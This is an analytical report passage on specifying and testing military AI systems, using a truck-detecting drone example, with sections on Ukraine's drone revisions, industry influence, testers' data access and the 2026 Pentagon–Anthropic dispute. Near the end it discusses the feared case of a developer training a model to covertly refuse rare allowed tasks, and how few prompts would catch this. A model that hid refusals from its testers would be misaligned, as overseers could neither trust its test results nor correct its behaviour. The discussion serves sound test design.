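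Companies normally change something between attempts, and it is reasonable to test a repaired drone again. But even if the repair does nothing, the drone gets another chance to pass by luck. The programme can allow for this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and making each one harder. With five attempts, the drone would need 44 trucks in a row, which brings the overall chance of a lucky pass back below 5 per cent. This also helps a good drone. One with a true rate of 95 per cent would pass at least one of the five harder tests 42 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for a single test of 29. The test report has to list every attempt, because readers who see only the last one will assume it was the first.

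Suppose the drone finds 87 out of 100 trucks, when it needed to find 96 to demonstrate a 90 per cent detection rate. An official suggests lowering the threshold to 85 per cent, which the drone appears to meet.

The test result doesn't demonstrate that the drone finds at least 85 per cent of trucks. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on its detection rate is about 80 per cent, meaning that a drone with a true rate of 80 per cent would score this well only about 5 per cent of the time. To demonstrate 85 per cent at the same confidence level, a drone would have to find at least 92 of the 100 trucks.

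The official should not go further and lower the threshold to 80 per cent merely because the existing data would just support it. Any drone would pass if officials chose the threshold after seeing its score and set it just low enough for the data to support. The new threshold must come from the mission, and the drone must meet it on trucks that were not used to choose it. That may be expensive. If the drone's true rate is 87 per cent, a test needs about 1,900 trucks to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating 85 per cent. If the money runs out well before that, the brigade should be told plainly that the drone has demonstrated 80 per cent, so that commanders can decide whether they can use it.

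### Trading one requirement against another

The 2025 guidebook would let a system miss one threshold if it exceeds an objective elsewhere and the mission still succeeds. Buyers normally consider a result above the objective not worth paying for, but such a result may become worth having when another part of the system falls short.

In the brigade's exercise, 80 trucks crossed the camera's view, the model raised alerts for 72, and the guns stopped 24. Suppose a new version finds only 85 per cent of the trucks in view but delivers its alerts much faster than the objective requires, so the guns stop 60 per cent of the trucks reported to them instead of 50.

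80 × 0.85 × 0.83 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 27

The other two factors, the share of alerts that reach the operator and the share the operator reports, do not change. The brigade stops 27 trucks instead of 24, although the drone misses its recall threshold. The trade is worthwhile as long as the faster alerts raise the guns' share to at least 53 per cent.

One exercise can't confirm the prediction from this calculation, because a difference between 24 and 27 trucks out of 100 could easily be luck. Testers would do better to measure the guns' share in many short trials, with fast and slow alerts, and then check the whole chain in an exercise.

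Some requirements should never be traded off against others. If the guns fire on alerts, stopping more trucks does not make up for hitting more civilian vehicles. The minimum values set for each condition need the same protection, because finding more trucks in clear air doesn't help a unit fighting in haze.

American policy is moving towards more trades. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the memorandum that began closing down the old joint requirements process, told the armed services to review their own processes, partly to give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for speed, lower cost or newer technology. Those benefits are good reasons to propose a trade, but the guidebook's condition is a better reason to accept one. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part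 of larger acquisition reform* (2025) quotes a service official who asked "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" when the department first announced the reform.

### Ukraine's revision cycle

Ukraine has gone further in revising weapons during a war than any other country in this literature. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, based on more than 50 interviews in 2024 and 2025, describes how Ukraine revises its drones.

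1. Soldiers describe a problem they face, instead of writing a technical specification. They may do this through personal contacts with engineers or at an organised challenge.
2. Companies build prototypes with their own money. The military normally gets involved only when a prototype is ready to try in realistic conditions.
3. Soldiers with combat experience sit on the commissions that evaluate the drone, and have a decisive voice. The tests include real electronic warfare.
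4. The defence ministry approves the drone, and almost 700 front-line units may then buy approved systems directly.
5. Companies keep changing the drone, sometimes every month, as the enemy finds ways to counter it.

Before the full-scale invasion, acquiring a new capability took about 11 years on average. According to CSIS, it has since taken 18 months on average, and small expendable systems can take as little as six. Of the four levels, the soldiers' problem stays fairly steady while the technical parameters change constantly.

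*Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop* (Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, 2026) describes the fastest part of the cycle. A platoon commander whose ground robot has failed can send the manufacturer a 15-second video and, in ideal conditions, receive a software patch or hardware change within days. Slower companies lock each batch's design for months and test on their own ranges with their own pilots.

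Drones bought in large orders to a fixed specification can be outdated on delivery. According to TechRadar's *The second life of drones*, the Ukrainian state buys drones in batches of 10,000 to 20,000, and by the time a batch arrives the enemy may be jamming its video frequency. A frequency that stayed usable for six months in 2023 now lasts three months or less in some areas. One workshop refits up to 2,000 drones a month, mostly by replacing the video transmitter. The manufacturer TAF Industries told dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, that any drone reaching the army three to six months late needs further work. TAF blamed army logistics, which suits its interests, but it also offered to update its old drones free of charge.

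Speed has not solved the quality problem. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), the commander of one drone crew says that a vehicle made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. A stable acceptance test could catch such faults however often the design changes. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk warn that "tested in Ukraine" may mean several rotations with front-line units or a single flight in a field near Lviv, so a buyer needs to know which version flew, where, and against what jamming. Approval can still be slow. One team told The Strategist that certifying its mobile repair workshop took nine months, although the team had written the criteria itself.

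The Ukrainian evidence strongly supports revising cheap drones quickly, although nobody can compare Ukraine with a similar country that kept its specifications fixed, and many of CSIS's interviewees helped to build the new system. CSIS itself would leave fighter jets, submarines and other large platforms on the traditional route. A bad update could endanger a submarine's crew, which is far more serious than a brigade losing a few drones.

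The kind of change matters even more for AI. Testers can check a new video transmitter in an afternoon, but a retrained truck detector needs the full regression test. Changing transmitters every month therefore does little to show that a brigade can safely accept a new model every month.

### A procedure for changing a specification

This evidence supports allowing revisions but controlling them, more tightly where a change could hide a failure. The programme office could require five steps.

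1. **Record the reason.** The proposer writes down which level is changing and what new fact about the enemy, the mission or the technology justifies it. "The drone scored 87" is not such a fact.
2. **Get independent approval.** The person who approves the change should not work for the company or depend on the programme's schedule. The users should have a say, as they do in Ukraine, although a unit that is desperate for drones may accept almost anything.
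3. **Issue a new version.** The old text stays on file, and test reports give the results against both the current version and the original.
4. **Test on fresh data.** The company must not have seen the data, and nobody may have used them to choose the new threshold.
5. **Renew the legal review if the use changes.** The 2025 guidebook notes that somebody has to judge which revised models and new applications need validating again, and the same person could record whether lawyers need to look at the change.

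Reporting results against the original specification helps prevent standards from slipping gradually. If officials could cut a threshold by two percentage points without senior approval, five cuts would lower the drone's threshold from 90 per cent to 80, even though each cut would look harmless on its own.

The approver also needs the power to decide that no revision is good enough. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS satellites before cancelling it in April 2026. GAO notes that the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act requires the new executives in charge of groups of programmes to develop systems in repeated cycles, and lets them change or end development of a capability.

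### Three changes to the drone's specification

The brigade makes the first proposal, which is to add the new nets to the test set. The reason is easy to record because scouts have photographed the nets and confirmed that the drone missed trucks. An independent tester approves the change within a day. A test unit then drapes captured nets over trucks and flies 60 trials. The drone can miss at most nine times and still demonstrate the 75 per cent minimum, but it misses 19 times. The drone, which met its specification on Monday, fails the revised one on Friday, although the model has not changed. The result is useful because the brigade now knows where the drone is weak. The company met the terms of the original contract, so the buyer would normally pay for the improvement.

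In the second proposal, the company asks the programme office to lower the minimum for haze from 75 to 70 per cent, because its update found only 105 of 150 trucks, or 70 per cent. The only reason on the form is the score, so the approver sends it back. The data wouldn't support the lower figure anyway, because 105 out of 150 demonstrates only about 63 per cent. If the brigade wants the update because it performs better at the edge of woodland, it would be more honest to take haze out of the operating envelope and keep the drone on the ground on hazy days, since the commander can see the effect of losing those days but could easily overlook a five-point cut in a table.

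The third proposal comes from the artillery, which wants to fire on alerts without waiting for an observer. No figure in the specification has to change, so a procedure that looked only at thresholds would miss the proposal. But the drone's purpose has changed, so the lawyers have to review it again and the false-positive limit has to be derived again. On roads where one vehicle in a hundred is military, cutting the share of alerts on civilian vehicles from one in ten to one in a hundred would require a false-positive rate of about 0.009 per cent, and the lawyers might still reject that share. To demonstrate that rate, testers would have to show the drone some 33,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm, so keeping the observer is likely to be much cheaper.

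A brigade under attack may not have time for all of this. The approver can save some time by authorising certain changes in advance, such as new frequencies within a stated band or new recordings that make the test harder. For anything else, the commander could sign a waiver that lets the brigade use a drone that falls below its threshold for 30 days, with an observer checking every alert. Unlike a revision, a waiver leaves the original figure in the specification, so the shortfall stays on record until somebody fixes it.

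## What companies contribute to specifications, and their conflicts of interest

The company that asked for a lower minimum in haze had an obvious interest in getting it, but it may also have been the only party that knew why the drone missed trucks there. Its engineers know what is feasible, for example that an infrared sensor would help the drone in haze but its weight would shorten flights by 15 minutes. They know how they trained the model, and that only 200 of its 60,000 training images show snow. They also have a list of failures from their own trials that nobody outside the company has seen. A programme office without this knowledge may ask for something impossible, or for much less than the company could deliver.

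A company has a conflict of interest because it gains from requirements that its own product already meets. Suppose three companies offer drones with the same price and false-positive rate.

| Drone's main sensor | Trucks found in clear air | Trucks found in haze |
|---|---|---|
| High-resolution camera | 96% | 74% |
| Camera with infrared | 91% | 86% |
| Radar | 88% | 88% |

The programme office asks each company what the specification should require. The camera company suggests at least 95 per cent in clear air. The infrared company suggests 90 per cent in clear air and 85 per cent in haze, and the radar company suggests 87 per cent in all weathers. All three suggestions sound reasonable, but each excludes the other two companies' drones.

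None of the companies has lied. They can supply the figures in the table, but to choose a drone the brigade also needs *h*, the share of trucks that pass in haze, which it can work out from its own weather records. The camera drone finds 96 − 22*h* per cent of all trucks, the infrared drone 91 − 5*h* and the radar drone 88. The camera drone therefore finds the most when *h* is below about 29 per cent, the infrared drone from there up to 60 per cent, and the radar drone above that.

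### From the first questionnaire to the contract

Companies can influence a specification before anyone writes it. A buyer often begins with a request for information, a questionnaire about what companies could supply that commits neither side. If the buyer asks "Can you find 95 per cent of trucks in clear air?", a camera company can say yes, and the buyer learns nothing about haze. The buyer would learn more by asking every company what it could achieve in each condition at several prices. Companies also need enough time to answer. The Pentagon's request in March 2026 for software to test AI models gave them 13 days, which is enough for a firm that already sells such software but very little for a newcomer.

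Companies also influence specifications through military experiments. In July 2024 the Pentagon held its first industry day for the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of trials of command software. *Pentagon to expand industry pool for CJADC2 experimentation* (Albon, 2024) reports that the aim was to settle a process for companies to bring their tools into future experiments. Officers who try a tool often discover a need they could not have described beforehand. But they can only try the tools included in the experiment, so the companies that supply those tools also influence what the officers later ask for.

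Prototypes give a company even more influence. Under US law, the department can award a production contract after a successful prototype without holding another competition, if it chose the prototype competitively. The prototype agreement's definition of success then largely serves as a specification. If it requires only a demonstration on open ground in clear weather, the camera company may win an order for thousands of drones before anyone has flown one in haze.

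Standards bodies are slower and get less attention. They depend on experts whose employers can spare them for years of meetings, and many of these employers are large companies. A definition that looks technical can favour one product. If a committee defined robustness as the share of its recall that a drone keeps in haze, the radar drone would get a perfect score, and its maker could show the certificate to buyers in deserts, where the drone is the worst of the three.

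Last, the two sides negotiate contract terms, usually in private. These terms settle who may see the training data, who pays for updates and what the buyer may use the system for. They can change what testers can check even if the specification stays the same.

### The reform of 1994

The Pentagon once tried to depend less on companies' judgment by specifying how products should be made. By the early 1990s it had tens of thousands of military specifications and standards, many of which dictated materials and processes. They kept out commercial suppliers and raised prices, and some described technology that industry had abandoned.

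In June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry reversed the preference for detailed military specifications. In his memorandum, *Specifications and Standards: A New Way of Doing Business*, he told programmes to use performance specifications for new systems, or non-government standards where that was impractical. They could cite a detailed military specification only as a last resort and with a waiver.

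The department then cancelled thousands of documents, and companies gained more freedom to choose commercial parts and methods. But some of the cancelled standards contained knowledge that had been hard to gain. In 1998 the department dropped its standard for reliability programmes, which had set out the work a company should do to find and fix weak parts. In 2005 it allowed programmes to cite military standards again without a waiver where these made sense. A new industry standard for reliability programmes, written with the department's help, did not appear until 2008.

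The Defense Science Board concluded in 2008 that the loss of specifications and standards had damaged the department's ability to run complex programmes. It also blamed deep cuts to acquisition and test staff and the retirement of experienced people, so nobody can say how much harm Perry's reform would have done alone. The combination matters for AI because a performance specification leaves the method to the company, and the buyer then needs people who can tell whether the method worked. The reform gave companies more freedom while the department was losing many of those people.

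### Ranking problems instead of approving documents

The brigade's drone would once have had to go through the joint requirements process, which began in 2003 and had a reputation for being slow. Breaking Defense reported that congressional officials put its timeline at 800 days and hoped to cut it to about five months. In August 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the process ended. The order returned responsibility for requirements to the individual services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

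The Department of War's memorandum directs the council of senior officers to stop approving the services' documents, as far as the law allows, and instead rank the joint force's "Key Operational Problems" every year. A second board, chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommends money for the problems near the top of the ranking. Starting with the 2027 budget, some of that money comes from a new reserve for solutions that have done well in experiments but have no regular funding.

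Companies take part through a third body, the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity (MEIA). The memorandum directs officials to use the MEIA to involve industry quickly, refine requirements through analysis and run repeated experiments on the ranked problems. The Department of War's *How We Execute* sets out a yearly cycle.

| Quarter | Planned work | Opening for companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Joint Staff and regional commands identify gaps; MEIA turns them into unclassified topics | No formal role |
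| 2 | MEIA releases the topics, holds industry days and invites proposals | Questions and briefings may affect the wording of the invitation |
| 3 | Officials judge the proposals; operators try the promising ones; leaders decide which to pursue | Demonstrations |
| 4 | Contract awards | Negotiation of terms |

The order of work is sensible because the military states its problem before companies offer solutions. The Department of War's *The MEIA Pipeline* also promises published requirements, feedback for every company and decisions that follow operators' views. If MEIA keeps those promises, a losing company could see whether changes had brought a requirement closer to a rival's product. The memorandum requires MEIA to follow procurement and ethics law but does not require a record of which company proposed which change.

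The Department of War's *For Industry Partners* described MEIA as a new pipeline whose funding and contracting routes were still being set up, with first awards in August 2026 at the earliest. There seems to be no public report of an award by early December 2026. The same page says that for companies, engaging now means "helping shape what gets funded". Early engagement favours companies that can afford to send people to Washington before there is anything to bid for.

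Few people defended the old process. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Breaking Defense that the council "never met a military service requirement they didn't like", which suggests that it was a weak check on bad requirements. Eric Felt, a former Air Force space official, pointed out that the most successful recent programmes had all been exempt from it. The exemptions may not explain that success, since officials may grant them to programmes that already have strong support. A serving official did see a loss, because the council had shown the rest of the joint force what each service was building. Without that, the Army might, for example, buy small drones that cannot cover the distances of the Pacific.

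The regional commanders who would fight with the equipment depend on others to get it. *Accelerating the Fielding of Capabilities for Combatant Commands* (Tran, 2026) argues that this often produces solutions that suit one service, with joint use as an afterthought. It proposes putting a regional commander in charge of a funded problem, with the power to reprioritise the capabilities meant to solve it. This would help with conflicts of interest as well as joint use. If companies join the discussion early and the eventual users do not, the companies' view of the problem is likely to prevail simply because nobody present knows the problem better.

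### The bargain over training data and diagnostics

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems describes a negotiation over testers' access to the training data and the model's internal diagnostics. Access makes testing stronger and less expensive, but companies protect both as proprietary.

Knowing how the drone's model was trained can save testers many trials. Without that knowledge, they might spread 60 trials evenly over 20 conditions, with three trucks in each. If the model finds only half of the trucks in snow, it still has a one in eight chance of finding all three, in which case the testers will record snow as safe. If they know that only 200 of the 60,000 training images show snow, they can run 20 of the 60 trials in snow and expect about 10 misses.

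Without access to the training data, testers also have no simple way to tell whether test images were used in training, which can inflate the score. Suppose the model finds 98 per cent of trucks in images it was trained on and 84 per cent in new ones. If half of the test images were also used in training, it will score 91 per cent and pass a 90 per cent threshold that it does not meet in the field.

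Diagnostics include the score behind each alert. Suppose a drone with a cut-off of 0.5 finds all 30 trucks in a test. If 12 of them scored between 0.50 and 0.55, slightly more haze could make the drone miss them, but a tester who sees only the alerts would not know this.

Companies have good reasons to be careful about sharing their images and models. Collecting and labelling the images may have cost more than designing the model, and some images may belong to another customer. Government test teams often include outside contractors' staff, who may work for a rival next year. An enemy who obtained the model could also take its time finding camouflage that defeats it.

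The US government generally gets wide rights in technical data when it paid for the development, narrower rights when a company paid, and something in between when they shared the cost. Commercial products usually come with the seller's standard licence. A drone company that trained its model with its own money can therefore refuse to hand over the training images unless the contract requires it to. According to AFACPO, a website on defence acquisition, the department's new manual on ordering and managing contractor-prepared data took effect on 21 November 2025, replacing one from 1993.

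Testers can often get what they need without owning anything. The company could:

- give the number of training images for each condition in the operating envelope;
- let cleared testers examine the images and scores in a locked room on its premises;
- compare hashes of its training images with hashes of the test images, so that neither side has to reveal a picture.

Comparing hashes finds only exact copies. Two neighbouring frames of one video have different hashes even though they show almost the same scene, so testers would still need to inspect a sample. The buyer should agree any arrangement while several companies are competing for the contract, because access will cost more once there is only one seller.

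### Tests by the company itself

Companies test their own models far more than any government office could, and the buyer should not ignore the results. But the company chooses the test conditions, when to stop testing and which runs to report, so it can mislead the buyer without falsifying anything. For example, it can fly only in good weather, or end a series of flights early when the results look favourable.

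A contract can remove much of this freedom by requiring the company to register each test before running it and to report every result. Government testers then check a random sample against the raw recordings. If the company reports 500 trials and 25 of the results are wrong, checking 60 trials has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the errors. This is much cheaper than repeating all 500 trials, but it can't reveal whether the company chose easy conditions, so testers also need to approve the list of conditions beforehand.

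According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluated each new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, before operational use. They gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. This account comes from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. The cloud providers are more independent than the developer, though a provider that earns money from hosting a model also has some interest in its approval.

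### Usage terms as a specification from the seller

A supplier's usage terms are a kind of specification that lists what the buyer may not use the product for. In 2026, two such terms led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see how the department used the model.

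In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve this. Testers can discover a model's refusals by trying prompts, but to discover a contractual ban, somebody has to compare the licence with the concept of employment.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The January 2026 AI strategy extended this condition to all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI made possible new forms of surveillance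 that existing law was not written to address. He said that Anthropic's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", that military decisions belonged to the department, and that Anthropic would help it move to another supplier if it wished.

Hegseth held that the department must have unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. He accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, raised practical objections. According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war.

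On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The courts have split. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the law on supply-chain risks. Deployed models were static, and Anthropic had no way to alter them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only specific reason for acting against Anthropic was distrust of the company. The judge stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

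On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

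The majority's fear has some basis as a testing problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, one of the judges called the model "a fundamental black box". If a developer trained a new version to refuse one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts would have only a 10 per cent chance of including such a request, and testers would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance. But the same arithmetic applies to every supplier of such models, including those that accept "all lawful uses", and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic planned to do anything like this.

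Anthropic gave two kinds of reason, which should be considered separately. One is that the model is not reliable enough for this use. That is a factual warning from the company that knows the model best, and a buyer should want to hear it. The department could write it into the specification as a limit on the operating envelope, and lift the limit when independent tests show that the model is reliable enough. The tests would also show if the company was wrong or too cautious.

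The claim "Nobody should do this, even though it is legal" cannot be tested. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the appeals case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objects to a supplier that becomes part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This objection has some force, especially if a unit in combat would have to call a company for permission. But a limit that both sides signed before the work began is an ordinary contract term, and the department had worked with these two limits for well over a year. A buyer would do better to settle forbidden uses before its staff come to depend on the product. In March 2026 the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

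### How India consults industry

In India, consultation with companies is a formal stage of buying defence equipment. Under the 2020 Defence Acquisition Procedure, the armed service that wants the equipment publishes a request for information on the defence ministry's website and meets the companies that respond. It uses their answers to draft "services qualitative requirements", which a staff committee approves before the ministry invites bids. Companies then bring their equipment to field trials, normally at their own expense.

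The procedure sorts requirements by what industry can already do. Some essential requirements must be met at the trials, while for others the winner may develop the capability after signing the contract. A third group is optional, like an American objective, but meeting these requirements earns a bidder an advantage when the ministry compares prices. For the drone, 70 per cent recall in haze could be essential at the trials, which all three companies' drones would meet, and 85 per cent could earn the advantage. A company whose drone already achieves 86 per cent will use the consultation to argue that 85 should be essential, which would remove the camera drone from the competition.

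Consultation can also produce a specification that no company can meet. People in India have long complained that officers combine the best feature from each company's brochure into one specification. In the example, such a specification would require the camera drone's 96 per cent in clear air and the radar drone's 88 per cent in haze, a combination that none of the three companies sells.

India's process leaves a clearer public record than private meetings do, and it fixes the requirements before trials begin. MEIA is supposed to let experiments change the requirements, which suits AI better because much of a learned model's behaviour emerges only in use. India has a similar route in its iDEX programme, which since 2018 has published military problems and given grants to start-ups that build prototypes. India's consultation is weaker on AI itself because, as Gowri found, the country's criteria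 for trustworthy defence AI are voluntary. A company can therefore help write a requirement for recall without anyone having to ask about its training data.

### Safeguards against capture

Competition between firms is the most useful protection, because rivals have a reason to expose each other's weaknesses. The radar company, for example, will explain how haze affects a camera. Competition helps less where the companies want the same thing, and all three would probably prefer to keep their training data private, test in mild weather and charge for updates. Rivals can share a weakness too, for instance if they all trained on the same public images. Keeping at least two companies interested after one has won also costs the buyer money. The Anthropic dispute suggests that this is worth paying for, because an army with a second tested model can refuse a supplier's terms, and a supplier can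 decline a use without leaving soldiers with no model.

Favouritism is easier to see when the programme office publishes its reason for each change. The office could also publish who proposed the change and how many known products would qualify before and after it. Raising the clear-air requirement from 90 to 95 per cent would cut the number from two to one, and readers would want to know which mission needed the extra five points. Some reasons have to stay secret. For example, a notice that the drone performs badly in haze would also help the enemy. In such cases, the office could publish a summary and give the full record to auditors and to bidders with security clearance.

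Withholding test data from companies prevents them from training on the answers, but this protection weakens each time a company learns its score. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of its model to a hidden test with 200 trucks and learns the score each time. Each version has a true detection rate of 88 per cent, but they make different mistakes. The scores will vary by chance, and the best will probably be about 92 per cent. The company can then offer a version that appears to beat the threshold, without having seen any of the test images. Testers can limit the number of submissions, report only a pass or a fail, and keep a final set of recordings that they use once.

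The last protection is a final test run by people outside the company whose careers do not depend on the result. This has been harder to provide since the cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office. The company should still take part. Its engineers can check beforehand that the testers have set up the drone correctly, because a loose cable or a wrong setting would make the result worthless. They can also comment on the draft report, as long as their comments appear next to the findings and do not replace them.

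Independent test results are more useful when the buyer keeps them. If a company claimed 95, 94 and 96 per cent for its last three updates and independent testers measured 88, 89 and 87, its claims were seven points too high on average. The programme office can take that into account when the company proposes the next threshold.
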